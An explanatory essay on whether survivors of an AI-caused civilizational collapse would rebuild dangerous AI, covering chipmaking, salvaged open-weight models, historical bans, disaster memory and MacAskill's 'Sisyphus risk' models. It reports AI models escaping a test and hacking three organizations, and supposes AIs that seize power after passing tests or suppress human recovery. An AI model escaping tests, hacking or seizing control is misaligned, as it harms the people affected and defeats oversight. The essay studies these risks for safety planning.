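A chipmaker melts extremely pure silicon, grows it into a single large crystal and slices the crystal into thin wafers. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and project a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface, add tiny amounts of other elements to change how the silicon conducts, and lay down insulators and metal wiring. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, aligning each with the one below to within a few billionths of a metre. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the air has to be far cleaner than in an operating theatre.

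The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet light. The machines that produce it fire a laser at droplets of molten tin in a vacuum and guide the light with mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it. So few companies can do each step that governments could monitor production fairly easily, as Barnett notes, but a war could also destroy the whole industry by hitting a few places.

New chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, according to Barnett, even with the rest of industry working. The first transistor dates from 1947. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Survivors with textbooks could avoid many dead ends, but they would still have to make the lenses, pumps, gases and measuring instruments for each generation of chips, often using computers from the previous one. They would also need enough customers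 to pay for the factories, and a small, poor world might not have them even if it knew exactly what to build.

Old AI knowledge could shorten this wait by reducing the number of chips people needed. If training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, it would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which assumes that the computing needed falls threefold each year. If the trend continued until a collapse in 2030, the number would be

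10,000 ÷ 3^8 ≈ 1.5

Someone with the right instructions could then train that model on two salvaged chips. Barnett cites estimates of annual improvement ranging from threefold to 60-fold, and warns that a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If people had reached that point before the collapse, a lack of new chip factories would no longer be the barrier.

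Survivors might not benefit so much. A model from 2022 is not dangerous in this sense, and the best models have needed more computing each year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains are smaller for models trained with little computing. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but for these models they found less than 100-fold. Transformers are much better than older designs mainly when they are large.

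Mertens and colleagues found that among major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, low score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold in about two years. But developers can improve small models by training them on the output of a large "teacher" model, which survivors could do only if a large model was still running.

### Old models on old machines

Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. Barnett says that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but the model can then run on a few. If someone had downloaded a model, survivors could therefore use AI long before they could train their own.

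Many people have downloaded the weights of AI models, since the developers of open-weight models let anyone do so. According to Epoch AI, these models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The largest still need a small server. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests, though small models often do worse in real use than on those tests. At a 2026 conference, the speaker Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on such a card would match one of today's largest open models by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026).

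Power would not be much of an obstacle. If a gaming computer draws 800 watts, one 400-watt solar panel producing a fifth of its rated output on average could run it for a little over two hours a day, given a battery. That much time with a model that has learned from much of the world's published science could be extremely valuable to a town with no engineer. Unlike a book, it could answer questions about a particular pump, translate a Japanese manual or explain the same chemistry lesson five different ways. It couldn't teach the parts of a craft that depend on touch, such as how hot steel feels under a hammer. It would also make mistakes, and a confident error about sulphuric acid or the dose of a drug could kill someone, so people would have to check its advice against books and small experiments.

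The same model could explain transformers, write the programs to train one and help design a chip factory. Even if nobody asked it about AI, it would help people rebuild the industry needed to make computers sooner. So it would probably both help survivors learn and let them build dangerous AI again sooner. It would also contain a good deal of published alignment research, and people could run experiments on it, which they couldn't do with a paper.

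How much surviving knowledge sped up the rebuilding of AI would depend on when the collapse came. Barnett is particularly worried about models that can do AI research, because they could find more efficient methods without any large training run. If people already had such models on their home computers, survivors would have a way to do new research as well as a record of past work. Progress on a few salvaged graphics cards would be slow, but it might be enough to improve the models they had.

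A downloaded model might also be unsafe in itself. A copy saved before the catastrophe and kept offline would be safer than one from a machine that a hostile AI could have reached, but even an untouched copy could have faults its developers missed.

This help would last only as long as the hardware. Survivors would need to copy the drives regularly, and the graphics cards might last for decades with light use. If they restarted chip production in that time, they would never lose AI. If they took a century or more, the old models would stop running long before new chips were available, and people would have only what they had written down. That might include a great deal of medicine and metalworking, and also instructions for building a new model if anyone had asked the old ones for them.

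## Would a rebuilt society develop dangerous AI again?

A society that had regained its computing power and knowledge of AI would still have to decide whether to build advanced AI. Its people would know, as nobody did the first time, that AI could bring down a civilization. They and their rivals would also know that the technology worked. The memory of the disaster would probably restrain them for a generation or two, but would be much less likely to do so for centuries.

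### Reasons to build it again

A rebuilt society would want AI for the same reasons people want it now, including cheaper labour, better medicine and stronger armed forces. Labour might matter even more after a collapse, because a country of five million people with few engineers would gain more from a machine that could do engineering than a country with many engineers would.

Whoever built dangerous AI again could keep much of the profit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines technologies that people chose not to pursue, or delayed, despite huge potential benefits. In several cases it was unclear whether any company or government could have captured those benefits for itself. The post predicts that AI will be more profitable for its developers than nuclear power or geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate.

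Rivals would make it harder to abstain. Suppose two countries have promised each other not to build advanced AI. Let *G* be what one of them would gain by building it, *L* what it would lose if the other built it first, *q* the probability that the other is cheating, and *D* the harm it expects from its own AI. It will break its promise if

*G* + *q* × *L* > *D*

With invented values of 5 for *G*, 40 for *L* and 15 for *D*, a country will cheat once it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to be cheating. Neither country has to be reckless for this to happen. Vivid memories of the collapse would raise *D*, and inspections would lower *q*, the perceived chance that the other country is cheating. But a country that expected its rival's AI to wreck the world anyway might see little extra harm in building its own.

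Survivors would also have less reason to doubt that advanced AI was possible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long argument between people who expect AI to transform society and sceptics. Bostrom, who belongs to the first group, said the transformation depended on technological progress continuing and superintelligence being feasible. If a superintelligence had caused the collapse, survivors would know that superintelligence was feasible. A collapse caused by a weaker system, such as one that helped someone design a plague, would leave that question open.

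Fisher and Severini add that people who believe in transformative AI feel pressure to get it first. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first. In a rebuilt society, nearly everyone might believe in transformative AI.

The same knowledge could make people more careful. Putz argues that a rebuilding society would realize very early that its predecessor had built something like human-level AI. He thinks this would radically change the politics of AI and plausibly make the problem easier the second time. A rebuilt society could set its rules before it had a chip factory, whereas today's governments began to debate AI seriously after companies had invested heavily in it.

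### Do powerful technologies always arrive?

Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991. The conjecture sets no deadline, so it is consistent with a delay of 170 years, but a delay that long could give people the time they need to learn how to control AI.

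Competition is the usual explanation for why technologies would be hard to avoid. A society may reject a technology because of its religion, laws or tastes, but if the technology brings wealth and military power, societies that accept it will tend to conquer or outgrow those that don't. People's choices could then matter a great deal in one country for a few decades, but much less across the world over several centuries.

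Matthijs Maas, who studies how to govern AI, thinks this view overlooks too many exceptions. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that people delayed or gave up even though many at the time thought they were inevitable. Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Maas suspects that we underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that were built are much better known than those that weren't.

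Some of his cases are less convincing. He says American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 20th century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries may explain more of the decline. Teller's bomb would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city. Few of his cases involve a technology that was both useful every day and able to decide a war, as advanced AI might be.

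Maas has also argued in *No True Scotland* that premodern societies should count as evidence. The Native American city of Cahokia, for instance, developed a complex hierarchy without writing. Such cases may be especially relevant to scattered survivors, whose societies could develop just as differently while they had little contact. Once these societies began to trade and fight with one another again, they would face the same competitive pressure as modern states.

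Preventing an AI catastrophe also requires more complete cooperation than preventing harm from most technologies. Nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power stations, but AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, 49 countries could refuse to build one and still be harmed if a fiftieth did.

Believing that AI is inevitable can weaken attempts to stop it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal argued on similar grounds that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible. Children in a rebuilt society might learn either that people chose to build the old AI or that every advanced society inevitably builds AI. The second lesson would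 give them less reason to try to prevent it.

### How long has restraint lasted?

Sandberg finds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective, but that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are large, or when many parties have a say.

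The table lists some of the better-known precedents. The dates for geoengineering and vaccine trials come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of technologies that people refrained from using despite a large incentive to use them.

| Technology | Who held back | Duration | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns | About 250 years, according to Maas | One government and little foreign threat |
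| Margarine | Canada | 1886–1949 | Lobbying by dairy farmers |
| Geoengineering | Governments and scientists | Since 1974 | Opposition to experiments |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | Since 1974, with exceptions | Medical ethics, backed by regulation |
| Weather weapons | Countries in a 1977 treaty | Since 1977 | The technology was unreliable |
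| Blinding laser weapons | Countries in a 1995 treaty | Since the 1990s | Little military interest |

The Japanese case is by far the longest, but the shoguns' government strictly controlled guns without eliminating them, so "ban" overstates it. Japan was also united, mostly at peace and largely closed to foreigners. It began to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853. Two other famous cases are doubtful. Sandberg says there is little evidence that the Ottoman Empire comprehensively banned printing, and that China's bans on overseas trade changed in purpose and strictness from one dynasty to the next.

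None of these examples shows a society giving up a profitable, militarily decisive technology for centuries while its rivals used it. The better-documented cases have lasted for decades, and several are still going, so we can't yet know how long they will last.

A restriction can reinforce itself, however. Nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition reduced construction from about 1970, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The stations stayed expensive, which discouraged new ones. If a rebuilt society restricted its first chip factories, it might keep chips scarce and expensive for much longer than the law alone could.

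An industry that profits from a ban will defend it, as Canada's dairy farmers defended the ban on margarine. In a rebuilt society, doctors, clerks and engineers might defend a ban on AI to protect their jobs, long after they stopped worrying about another collapse.

A taboo among scientists can disappear much faster. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. The reluctance to study geoengineering had depended heavily on a few respected people, though nobody has yet deployed the technology on a large scale.

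Maas thinks several features of AI make restraint harder. People gave up some earlier technologies because development would be long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, because one institution controlled the work, or because the public disliked the technology. Public dislike of AI could be intense after a catastrophe. But companies could still sell each improvement, from software that sorts mail to software that runs a factory, so a society could gradually approach dangerous AI without deciding to build it.

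### How long do people act on the memory of a disaster?

The best long-run evidence comes from floods. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded around the time of seven great floods between 1118 and 1845. They measured how high each settlement stood above the nearest river or stream. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years, they founded them about as low as they had before the flood.

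Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depended on living witnesses and that chronicles did little to change where ordinary people built. They think a warning fades unless it is repeated about once a generation.

Their data also fit another explanation. People needed water every day, while a great flood came once in several generations, so later settlers may have remembered the danger and accepted it. That would be no more reassuring for AI, which would also offer daily benefits at the risk of a rare disaster.

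The shift to higher ground was also larger outside the basin of the Vltava, the river whose floods the researchers used to choose their dates. They suggest the same floods struck much of central Europe, but the larger shift there makes it harder to be sure that the floods caused the change. Within the basin, settlements founded after floods stood higher and higher over the centuries. This might mean some of the lesson survived, or only that later settlers were moving into hillier country.

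People's response to a disaster also seems to depend on how safe they feel. *Nighttime light data reveal how flood protection shapes human proximity to rivers* finds that societies with little flood protection tend to resettle further from rivers after damaging floods. A rebuilt society might likewise avoid AI while it had no defence against it, then develop it again once researchers announced a promising alignment method, whether or not the method worked.

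A worldwide collapse would be much harder to forget than a flood. Every family would have lost people, and ruined cities would remain for centuries. But people might disagree about the cause. If an AI had provoked a nuclear war, some survivors would blame the AI and others the country that fired first. If governments had shut down the grid to stop the AI, survivors who had gone hungry might blame the governments. AI Impacts observes that Chernobyl could have taught the public to demand better reactors, but many people concluded that nuclear power should end. After an AI catastrophe, people could make the opposite mistake and fear only the kind of AI that had failed.

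MacAskill doubts that the memory would help much. He does not think the 1918 influenza, let alone the sixth-century plague of Justinian, made people better prepared for Covid-19. A reader replied that past epidemics probably did improve the response, because scientists developed effective vaccines very quickly.

They may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of memory. Few people in 2020 had changed how they lived because of the 1918 flu. But vaccine researchers had spent years working on the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, both of which had appeared in the previous two decades. The reader's example therefore shows the value of recent experience and working laboratories, but it is little evidence of what people can learn from a disaster a century old.

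The same pandemic shows how an institution can preserve a lesson. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After the public learned of it, the United States passed a law in 1974 that created ethics boards for medical research. In 2020, ethical concerns still held back trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with Covid-19. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The boards kept a rule in force despite that possible loss of life, partly because people blame regulators for the harm they allow and rarely for the benefits they prevent.

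Whether a rebuilt society still had living memory of the catastrophe would depend on how quickly it recovered. If a spared country such as Australia made advanced chips again within 30 years, people who had lived through the collapse would still be running its government. If chips took 200 years to return, about eight generations would have passed, and people could have passed on the warning only through laws, schools and customs.

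### Could a ban outlast the recovery?

People might obey a ban on advanced AI for 150 years without giving anything up, because they could not build it anyway. The ban would require a sacrifice only when they could make chips again, and by then everyone who had witnessed the catastrophe would be dead. A long period of obedience would therefore be poor evidence that the ban would hold once people could break it.

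MacAskill describes what he calls a "Butlerian backlash", after the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In his example, people survive the arrival of superintelligence after several frightening close calls. A religious or ideological movement then bans advanced AI, while the population shrinks for centuries and technology decays. Eventually the population grows again and people face AI once more, so the ban only delays a second attempt.

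Some prohibitions have lasted far longer. Jews and Muslims have avoided pork for well over a thousand years, though AI Impacts lists dietary rules among the cases it hasn't yet investigated. Religious families repeat these rules at meals and teach them to their children, the kind of repetition that Fanta and colleagues found missing for floods. But a religious ban on AI would face military pressure that dietary rules don't, because people could discover that a neighbour's army was using AI.

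The number of independent powers would therefore matter a great deal. If each of *n* countries has a probability *h* of abandoning the ban in any year, and their decisions are independent, then

P(nobody has abandoned it after *t* years) = (1 − *h*)^(*n* × *t*)

Suppose each government has a 0.1% chance of abandoning the ban in any given year. A single world government would have an 82% chance of keeping the ban for 200 years, while ten countries acting independently would have only a 14% chance of all keeping it. The ten would do better if they inspected one another's factories and punished cheating, and worse if one country's suspicions led others to abandon the ban. The calculation should mostly leave out the years before anyone can make chips, because there would be no real ban to abandon yet.

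Large chip factories would fit Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban quite well, since they are expensive, easy to see and, at first, few in number. Sandberg also notes that people rarely know a technology's dangers when they could do most to shape it. But survivors would already know where the early steps towards AI had led, so they could watch for them.

Deciding what to prohibit would be harder. A ban on all computer chips would be fairly easy to check, but it would deny people much of modern medicine and engineering, so they could never fully recover. A ban on only the most powerful AI would let them recover but would require a threshold. Barnett warns that nobody currently knows how much computing hardware would be too much, or how to measure whether a system is dangerous. The hardware limit would also have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. AI Impacts adds that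 a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine.

Survivors could also choose the order in which they developed technologies. Sandberg recommends speeding up those that reduce risk, including safer substitutes for dangerous ones. For example, a rebuilt society could allow narrow AI programs that forecast the weather or design medicines, and hold back systems that plan and act for themselves. People would find it easier to give up general AI if they already had most of what they wanted from it. The risk is that the chips and skills behind the narrow programs would also make general AI easier to build.

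The best time to agree on a ban might be soon after the collapse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years after the Second World War as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the plan failed. One lesson researchers draw for AI is that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. After a collapse, perhaps no country would have a lead, so all could give up advanced AI on equal terms. But there might also be no governments able to negotiate, and by the time there were, one might already be ahead.

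### What the warnings of 2026 changed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before. These incidents caused far less damage than a collapse would, but they give some idea of how governments and companies respond to a warning.

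Two months later, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In early December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring external auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies have until 31 December, and they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

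Within about five months of the disclosures, the companies had promised more checks on their work, and the accord left them free to continue it. The incidents may not have caused the accord, and promises made in December are weak evidence of what the companies will do next year. But the episode suggests that a fairly harmless warning is not enough to make people stop.

Larger accidents have had larger effects. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations in 2011, the year of the Fukushima disaster. An AI catastrophe would be far worse than either, so the survivors themselves would probably accept much stricter limits on AI than governments do now. But France kept building reactors after Chernobyl, and a ban on AI might work only if every country accepted it.

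### Would the new institutions be better or worse?

MacAskill expects a society that has been through a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and impartial, and less open-minded about morality. He thinks the world is unusually democratic now, so a second run through history would probably produce less democracy. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, writing in 2015, also feared that a catastrophe could stop or reverse social progress and strengthen authoritarian governments relative to open societies.

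In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, an EA Forum essay drafted in September 2025, OscarD (2026) thinks they are too confident. He considers a nuclear war that breaks out as countries compete to build superintelligence. Such a war would devastate the United States and Europe, but also China, Russia and much of Africa and the Middle East. The places that would suffer least, including Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic, so democracies might make up a larger share of the surviving states than they do today.

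OscarD also argues that democracy has arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois, and in Tlaxcala in present-day Mexico. The count comes from a list of 74 civilizations that the AI model Claude compiled and scored for how democratic they were and how much earlier democracies had influenced them. OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases by hand and calls the evidence weak.

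It is weak for several reasons. The answer depends on which societies Claude included and how it defined democracy, and a historian might draw both lines differently. Many of the 74 societies influenced one another, so they are not 74 separate trials. If we ignore this and give every isolated society a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one of 36 would do so is

1 − (70 ÷ 74)^36 ≈ 86%

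But on average, only about two of the 36 would be democratic. Those two would help with AI only if they led the recovery or influenced the societies that did. OscarD thinks they might, because democratic institutions seem to support long-run economic growth, and because people in places like Australia would remember democracy for a long time and want it back.

The geographical argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to nuclear war. A plague, or an AI that attacked power grids everywhere, could leave a different set of survivors. Australia's government might also become less democratic while it rationed food and guarded its coast.

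OscarD expects a mixed result on values. Ruthless people might do well at first by looting, but cooperative communities would probably do better within a few years. Later generations would also inherit some moral progress, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, gives this some historical support. It reports that societies with wider political participation tended to recover better from major catastrophes. It also notes that democracies have generally handled recent crises better than other governments, though democracy is now in some decline.

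Even if democracy returned, it might not prevent dangerous AI. The United States is a democracy, and its companies are among the leaders in building advanced AI. In a democracy, voters who fear a technology can stop it, as Italian voters showed, but voters who want cheaper medicine or a stronger army can also push for it. Trust between countries may matter more than how each one governs itself, because it affects whether they believe one another's promises. If MacAskill is right that survivors would be less trusting, they could be very afraid of AI and still race to build it.

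In a reply to OscarD, Denkenberger also worries that a society could build advanced AI during a period of bad values and give the AI those values permanently, even if good values would otherwise have eventually returned. Denkenberger adds that a catastrophe could make a worldwide totalitarian government more likely, and that such a government might never fall.

MacAskill sees a modest case for putting power in fewer hands. If one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and most military force, fewer governments could start a global war. His argument is about preventing another collapse, but it also applies to the race for AI. A society with no serious rivals could spend decades on alignment without fearing that someone else would build advanced AI first. The first country to rebuild its industry might have such a lead for a while, though in the 19th century other countries began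 copying British industry within decades.

One of MacAskill's readers doubts that a single world power would be so stable. Rulers sometimes treat their people well because they need support against foreign enemies. Without that threat, they might exploit their people to the point of revolt. A dominant government could also decide to build dangerous AI, with nobody outside it to object or give a second opinion. With several powers, a reckless plan is more likely to meet opposition, but each power has more reason to fear that another will build the AI first. A small group of chipmaking countries that inspected one another's factories might limit both dangers, provided they reached an agreement before any of them had a decisive lead.

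## How likely is a second attempt to fail?

No society has finished a first attempt at advanced AI, so nobody can measure the chance that a rebuilt society would fail at a second. But we can work out how that chance depends on the danger of each attempt and the odds of recovering in between. If AI caused the collapse, the second attempt would probably be more dangerous than the first had seemed, unless the survivors learn from what went wrong.

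### Sisyphus risk

In December 2025 MacAskill published a draft essay, written in about a day with heavy help from AI, on "Sisyphus risk", named after the Greek king who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill. This is the extra existential risk that comes from having to develop advanced AI again after a catastrophe sets civilization back. For example, if people aligned a superintelligence but a war or a plague then set civilization back by a century or more, their descendants would have to develop advanced AI and solve alignment again.

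Let *p* be the chance that one run through the time of perils ends in existential catastrophe, and *q* the chance that a run that avoids this ends in a catastrophic setback. MacAskill assumes that people always recover from a setback. If there can be only one, humanity can be lost in the first run, or it can survive the first run, suffer a setback and be lost in the second:

P(existential catastrophe) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

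If *p* and *q* are both 10%, this comes to 10% + 0.9%, or 10.9%.

Setbacks might also happen again and again. People who recover from one are then back where they started, with the same chance *E* of eventually being lost, so

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *E*

and therefore

*E* = *p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*)

With the same 10% values, *E* is 0.1 ÷ 0.91, or 11.0%. Allowing unlimited reruns adds only a tenth of a percentage point, because few civilizations would suffer two setbacks.

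The effect is larger for particular dangers. Ord estimates about a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century. MacAskill supposes there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that forces a rerun, and that the rerun has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The possible rerun then adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, five times the direct risk. Even so, preventing setbacks is usually less urgent than making each run safer. When *p* and *q* are both 10%, cutting *p* by one percentage point lowers the eventual risk ten times as much as the same cut to *q*, because *p* applies to every run.

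One reader thinks 10% is too high for *q*. AI systems and robots don't catch diseases or need crops, so if they were already running the mines and power stations when a plague struck, people might never lose advanced AI. That is a good reason to lower the estimate for plagues, but a nuclear war could destroy the data centres and robots too.

In MacAskill's model, people have already aligned a superintelligence before the collapse, so a second attempt exposes them again to a danger they had escaped. After most AI-caused collapses, the survivors would never have aligned one, so a second attempt would give them another chance to do it.

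### When AI caused the collapse

The model needs three outcomes to cover this case. The version here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An attempt succeeds with probability *g*, which means that people develop advanced AI, keep control of it and leave the time of perils. It ends in terminal failure with probability *x*, and in a survivable collapse with probability *s*. The three add up to 1. After a collapse, people recover with probability *r* and try again with the same odds as before. If *S* is the chance that they eventually succeed, then

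*S* = *g* + *s* × *r* × *S*

and therefore

*S* = *g* ÷ (1 − *r* × *s*)

Suppose *g* is 75%, *x* is 15% and *s* is 10%. Survivors of a collapse must first recover, so their chance of eventual success is *r* × *S*.

| Chance of recovery | Eventual success, before the first attempt | Eventual success, just after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.4% | 74.2% |
| 30% | 77.3% | 23.2% |
| 0% | 75.0% | 0% |

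Before the first attempt, the chance of recovery has little effect on the chance of eventual success, because only one attempt in ten ends in a collapse. Even if recovery were certain, the chance of eventual success would rise to only 83.3%. After a collapse, the chance of recovery matters far more, because the survivors can succeed only if they recover.

A failure can be terminal without killing everyone. MacAskill thinks the human species continues in most futures where AI disempowers humanity. Those futures still count towards *x*, because people in them cannot make a second attempt. He also thinks that if a plague wiped out humanity, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. That species might build AI too, but this would not help anyone who wants human beings to have a future.

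A surviving AI that suppresses rebuilding lowers *r*. Let *a* be the chance that such an AI exists and keeps people from ever recovering, and *b* the chance that people would recover if nothing suppressed them. Then

*r* = (1 − *a*) × *b*

If *b* is 90% and *a* is two-thirds, *r* falls to 30% and the survivors' chance of eventual success falls from 74% to 23%, even though the second attempt is no more dangerous. An AI that only delays recovery lowers *r* by much less, since people may outlast it. An AI that takes full control during the catastrophe already counts as a terminal failure, so it shouldn't also reduce *r*.

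MacAskill's setbacks can go into the same formula. Suppose that after each success there is a further chance *q* of a setback, from which people also recover with probability *r*. The chance that they eventually reach lasting safety becomes

*g* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *r* × (*s* + *g* × *q*))

If *r* is 90% and *q* is 10%, the possibility of losing an aligned AI lowers the result by only about two percentage points, from 82.4% to 80.1%.

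A much bigger weakness is the assumption that every attempt has the same odds. Scarcer resources, the survivors' institutions, and the failure of the first attempt could each change them.

### Chance or ignorance?

One of MacAskill's readers objects that some risks recur in a second attempt and others do not. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing tails on every toss. A trick coin that has either two heads or two tails also seems to have a 50% chance of landing tails if nobody has looked at it, but the first toss shows how it will land every time after that.

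Some of the danger from AI depends on chance, like the toss of a fair coin. An engineer might notice a serious fault the day before a company releases a model, or the day after. Other dangers are more like a trick coin that lands the same way every time. The usual training methods may or may not be able to produce a superintelligence that does what people intend, and repeating the attempt with the same methods wouldn't change whether they can.

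Philosophers disagree about how hard alignment is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that it faces several challenges, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that they haven't shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Much of what they disagree about would have the same answer for any civilization that built the same kind of AI, including a rebuilt one.

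Another reader points out that most risks combine luck with uncertainty about whether an attempt is fairly safe or very dangerous. Suppose people think alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that 5% of attempts fail, or hard, so that 60% do, counting both terminal failures and survivable collapses. The first attempt then has a 32.5% chance of failing, the average of the two rates.

Now imagine 1,000 civilizations in this position, 500 where alignment is easy and 500 where it is hard.

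| | First attempt fails | First attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 25 | 475 |
| Alignment is hard | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 325 | 675 |

Of the 325 that failed, 300 were facing the hard version of the problem. If they try again in the same way, their average risk is

(300 × 60% + 25 × 5%) ÷ 325 ≈ 56%

For those that succeeded, it is

(200 × 60% + 475 × 5%) ÷ 675 ≈ 21%

In MacAskill's scenario, people who have aligned a superintelligence once would probably find it easier than they had feared to do it again. MacAskill accepts this objection and agrees that misalignment should be less of a risk in the second attempt than in the first. He adds that pandemics seem to depend more on luck, so surviving one dangerous period is weaker evidence that people would survive the next.

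After an AI-caused collapse, a second attempt would have a 56% chance of failing, compared with the 32.5% that people had expected the first time. If it also failed, the estimate for a third attempt would rise to nearly 60%. The estimates would rise because people would have learned that alignment was probably hard all along, not because it had become harder.

### How much should a collapse change the estimate?

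The jump to 56% assumes that a survivable collapse is as good a sign of a hard problem as any other failure. It may not be. If alignment is easy, the AI that goes wrong may be a weak or poorly run system that people can stop, whereas if it is hard, failures may more often be terminal. Suppose that 80% of failures are survivable when alignment is easy, but only 20% when it is hard. A survivable collapse then happens in 4% of attempts in the easy case and 12% in the hard one. It makes the hard case 75% likely instead of 92%, and the risk of the next attempt comes to

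75% × 60% + 25% × 5% ≈ 46%

That is still well above 32.5%, but survivors could take some encouragement from the fact that they had survived.

The first society might also have failed because it was careless. Perhaps its companies were racing, its government wasn't paying attention, or somebody ignored a warning. A new society could be more careful. If the difference between a 5% risk and a 60% risk came entirely from how well a society behaved, and each new society was equally likely to behave well or badly, the second attempt would have a 32.5% risk of failure, the same as the first. If the difference was equally likely to come from the problem or from the society, the estimate would be halfway between 32.5% and 56%, or about 44%.

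MacAskill, by contrast, argues that a later society would probably handle AI worse than ours. He thinks present society is on track to handle it unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. In his example, existential risk from AI is 5% in the first attempt and 20% in a second, and there is a 10% chance that a second is needed. The second attempt then adds about two percentage points of risk, 40% as much as the first.

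That argument is much weaker if the first society caused a collapse. Its failure would be some evidence that it had not handled AI unusually well, so the next society might be more competent. But competence might not be enough if the problem was hard. Survivors might be tempted to blame their ancestors' greed or stupidity instead of asking whether anyone could have succeeded.

The cause of the collapse matters too. A plague that people made with an obedient AI would be very weak evidence that alignment is hard, while a system that had passed every test and then tried to seize power would be much stronger evidence.

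### Making the second attempt safer

Survivors would have to cut the risk by about 42% to bring it from 56% down to the original 32.5%. Halving it would bring it to 28%, making the second attempt slightly safer than the first had seemed.

People making a second attempt could change their method, unlike someone tossing the same coin again. If one way of training AI had ended in disaster, they could rule it out and try another, or stop at weaker systems that they could control. But they would need to know which method had failed.

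A slower attempt could give a rebuilt society more time to find a better alignment method. The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that a delay would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. A shortage of chips might delay a rebuilt society whether or not anyone chose it, but the delay would help only if people used it to work on alignment.

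If investors studied the old records as eagerly as Putz expects, the second attempt could be faster than the first. Faster growth could make a society richer and less inclined to fight over what it had, but AI might also improve too quickly for researchers to keep up. Putz doesn't say which effect would be stronger. Safety probably depends most on how much time people have between the first worrying systems and the first ones they can't stop. For example, a century of slow rebuilding followed by a two-year race could be more dangerous than 20 years of steady progress.

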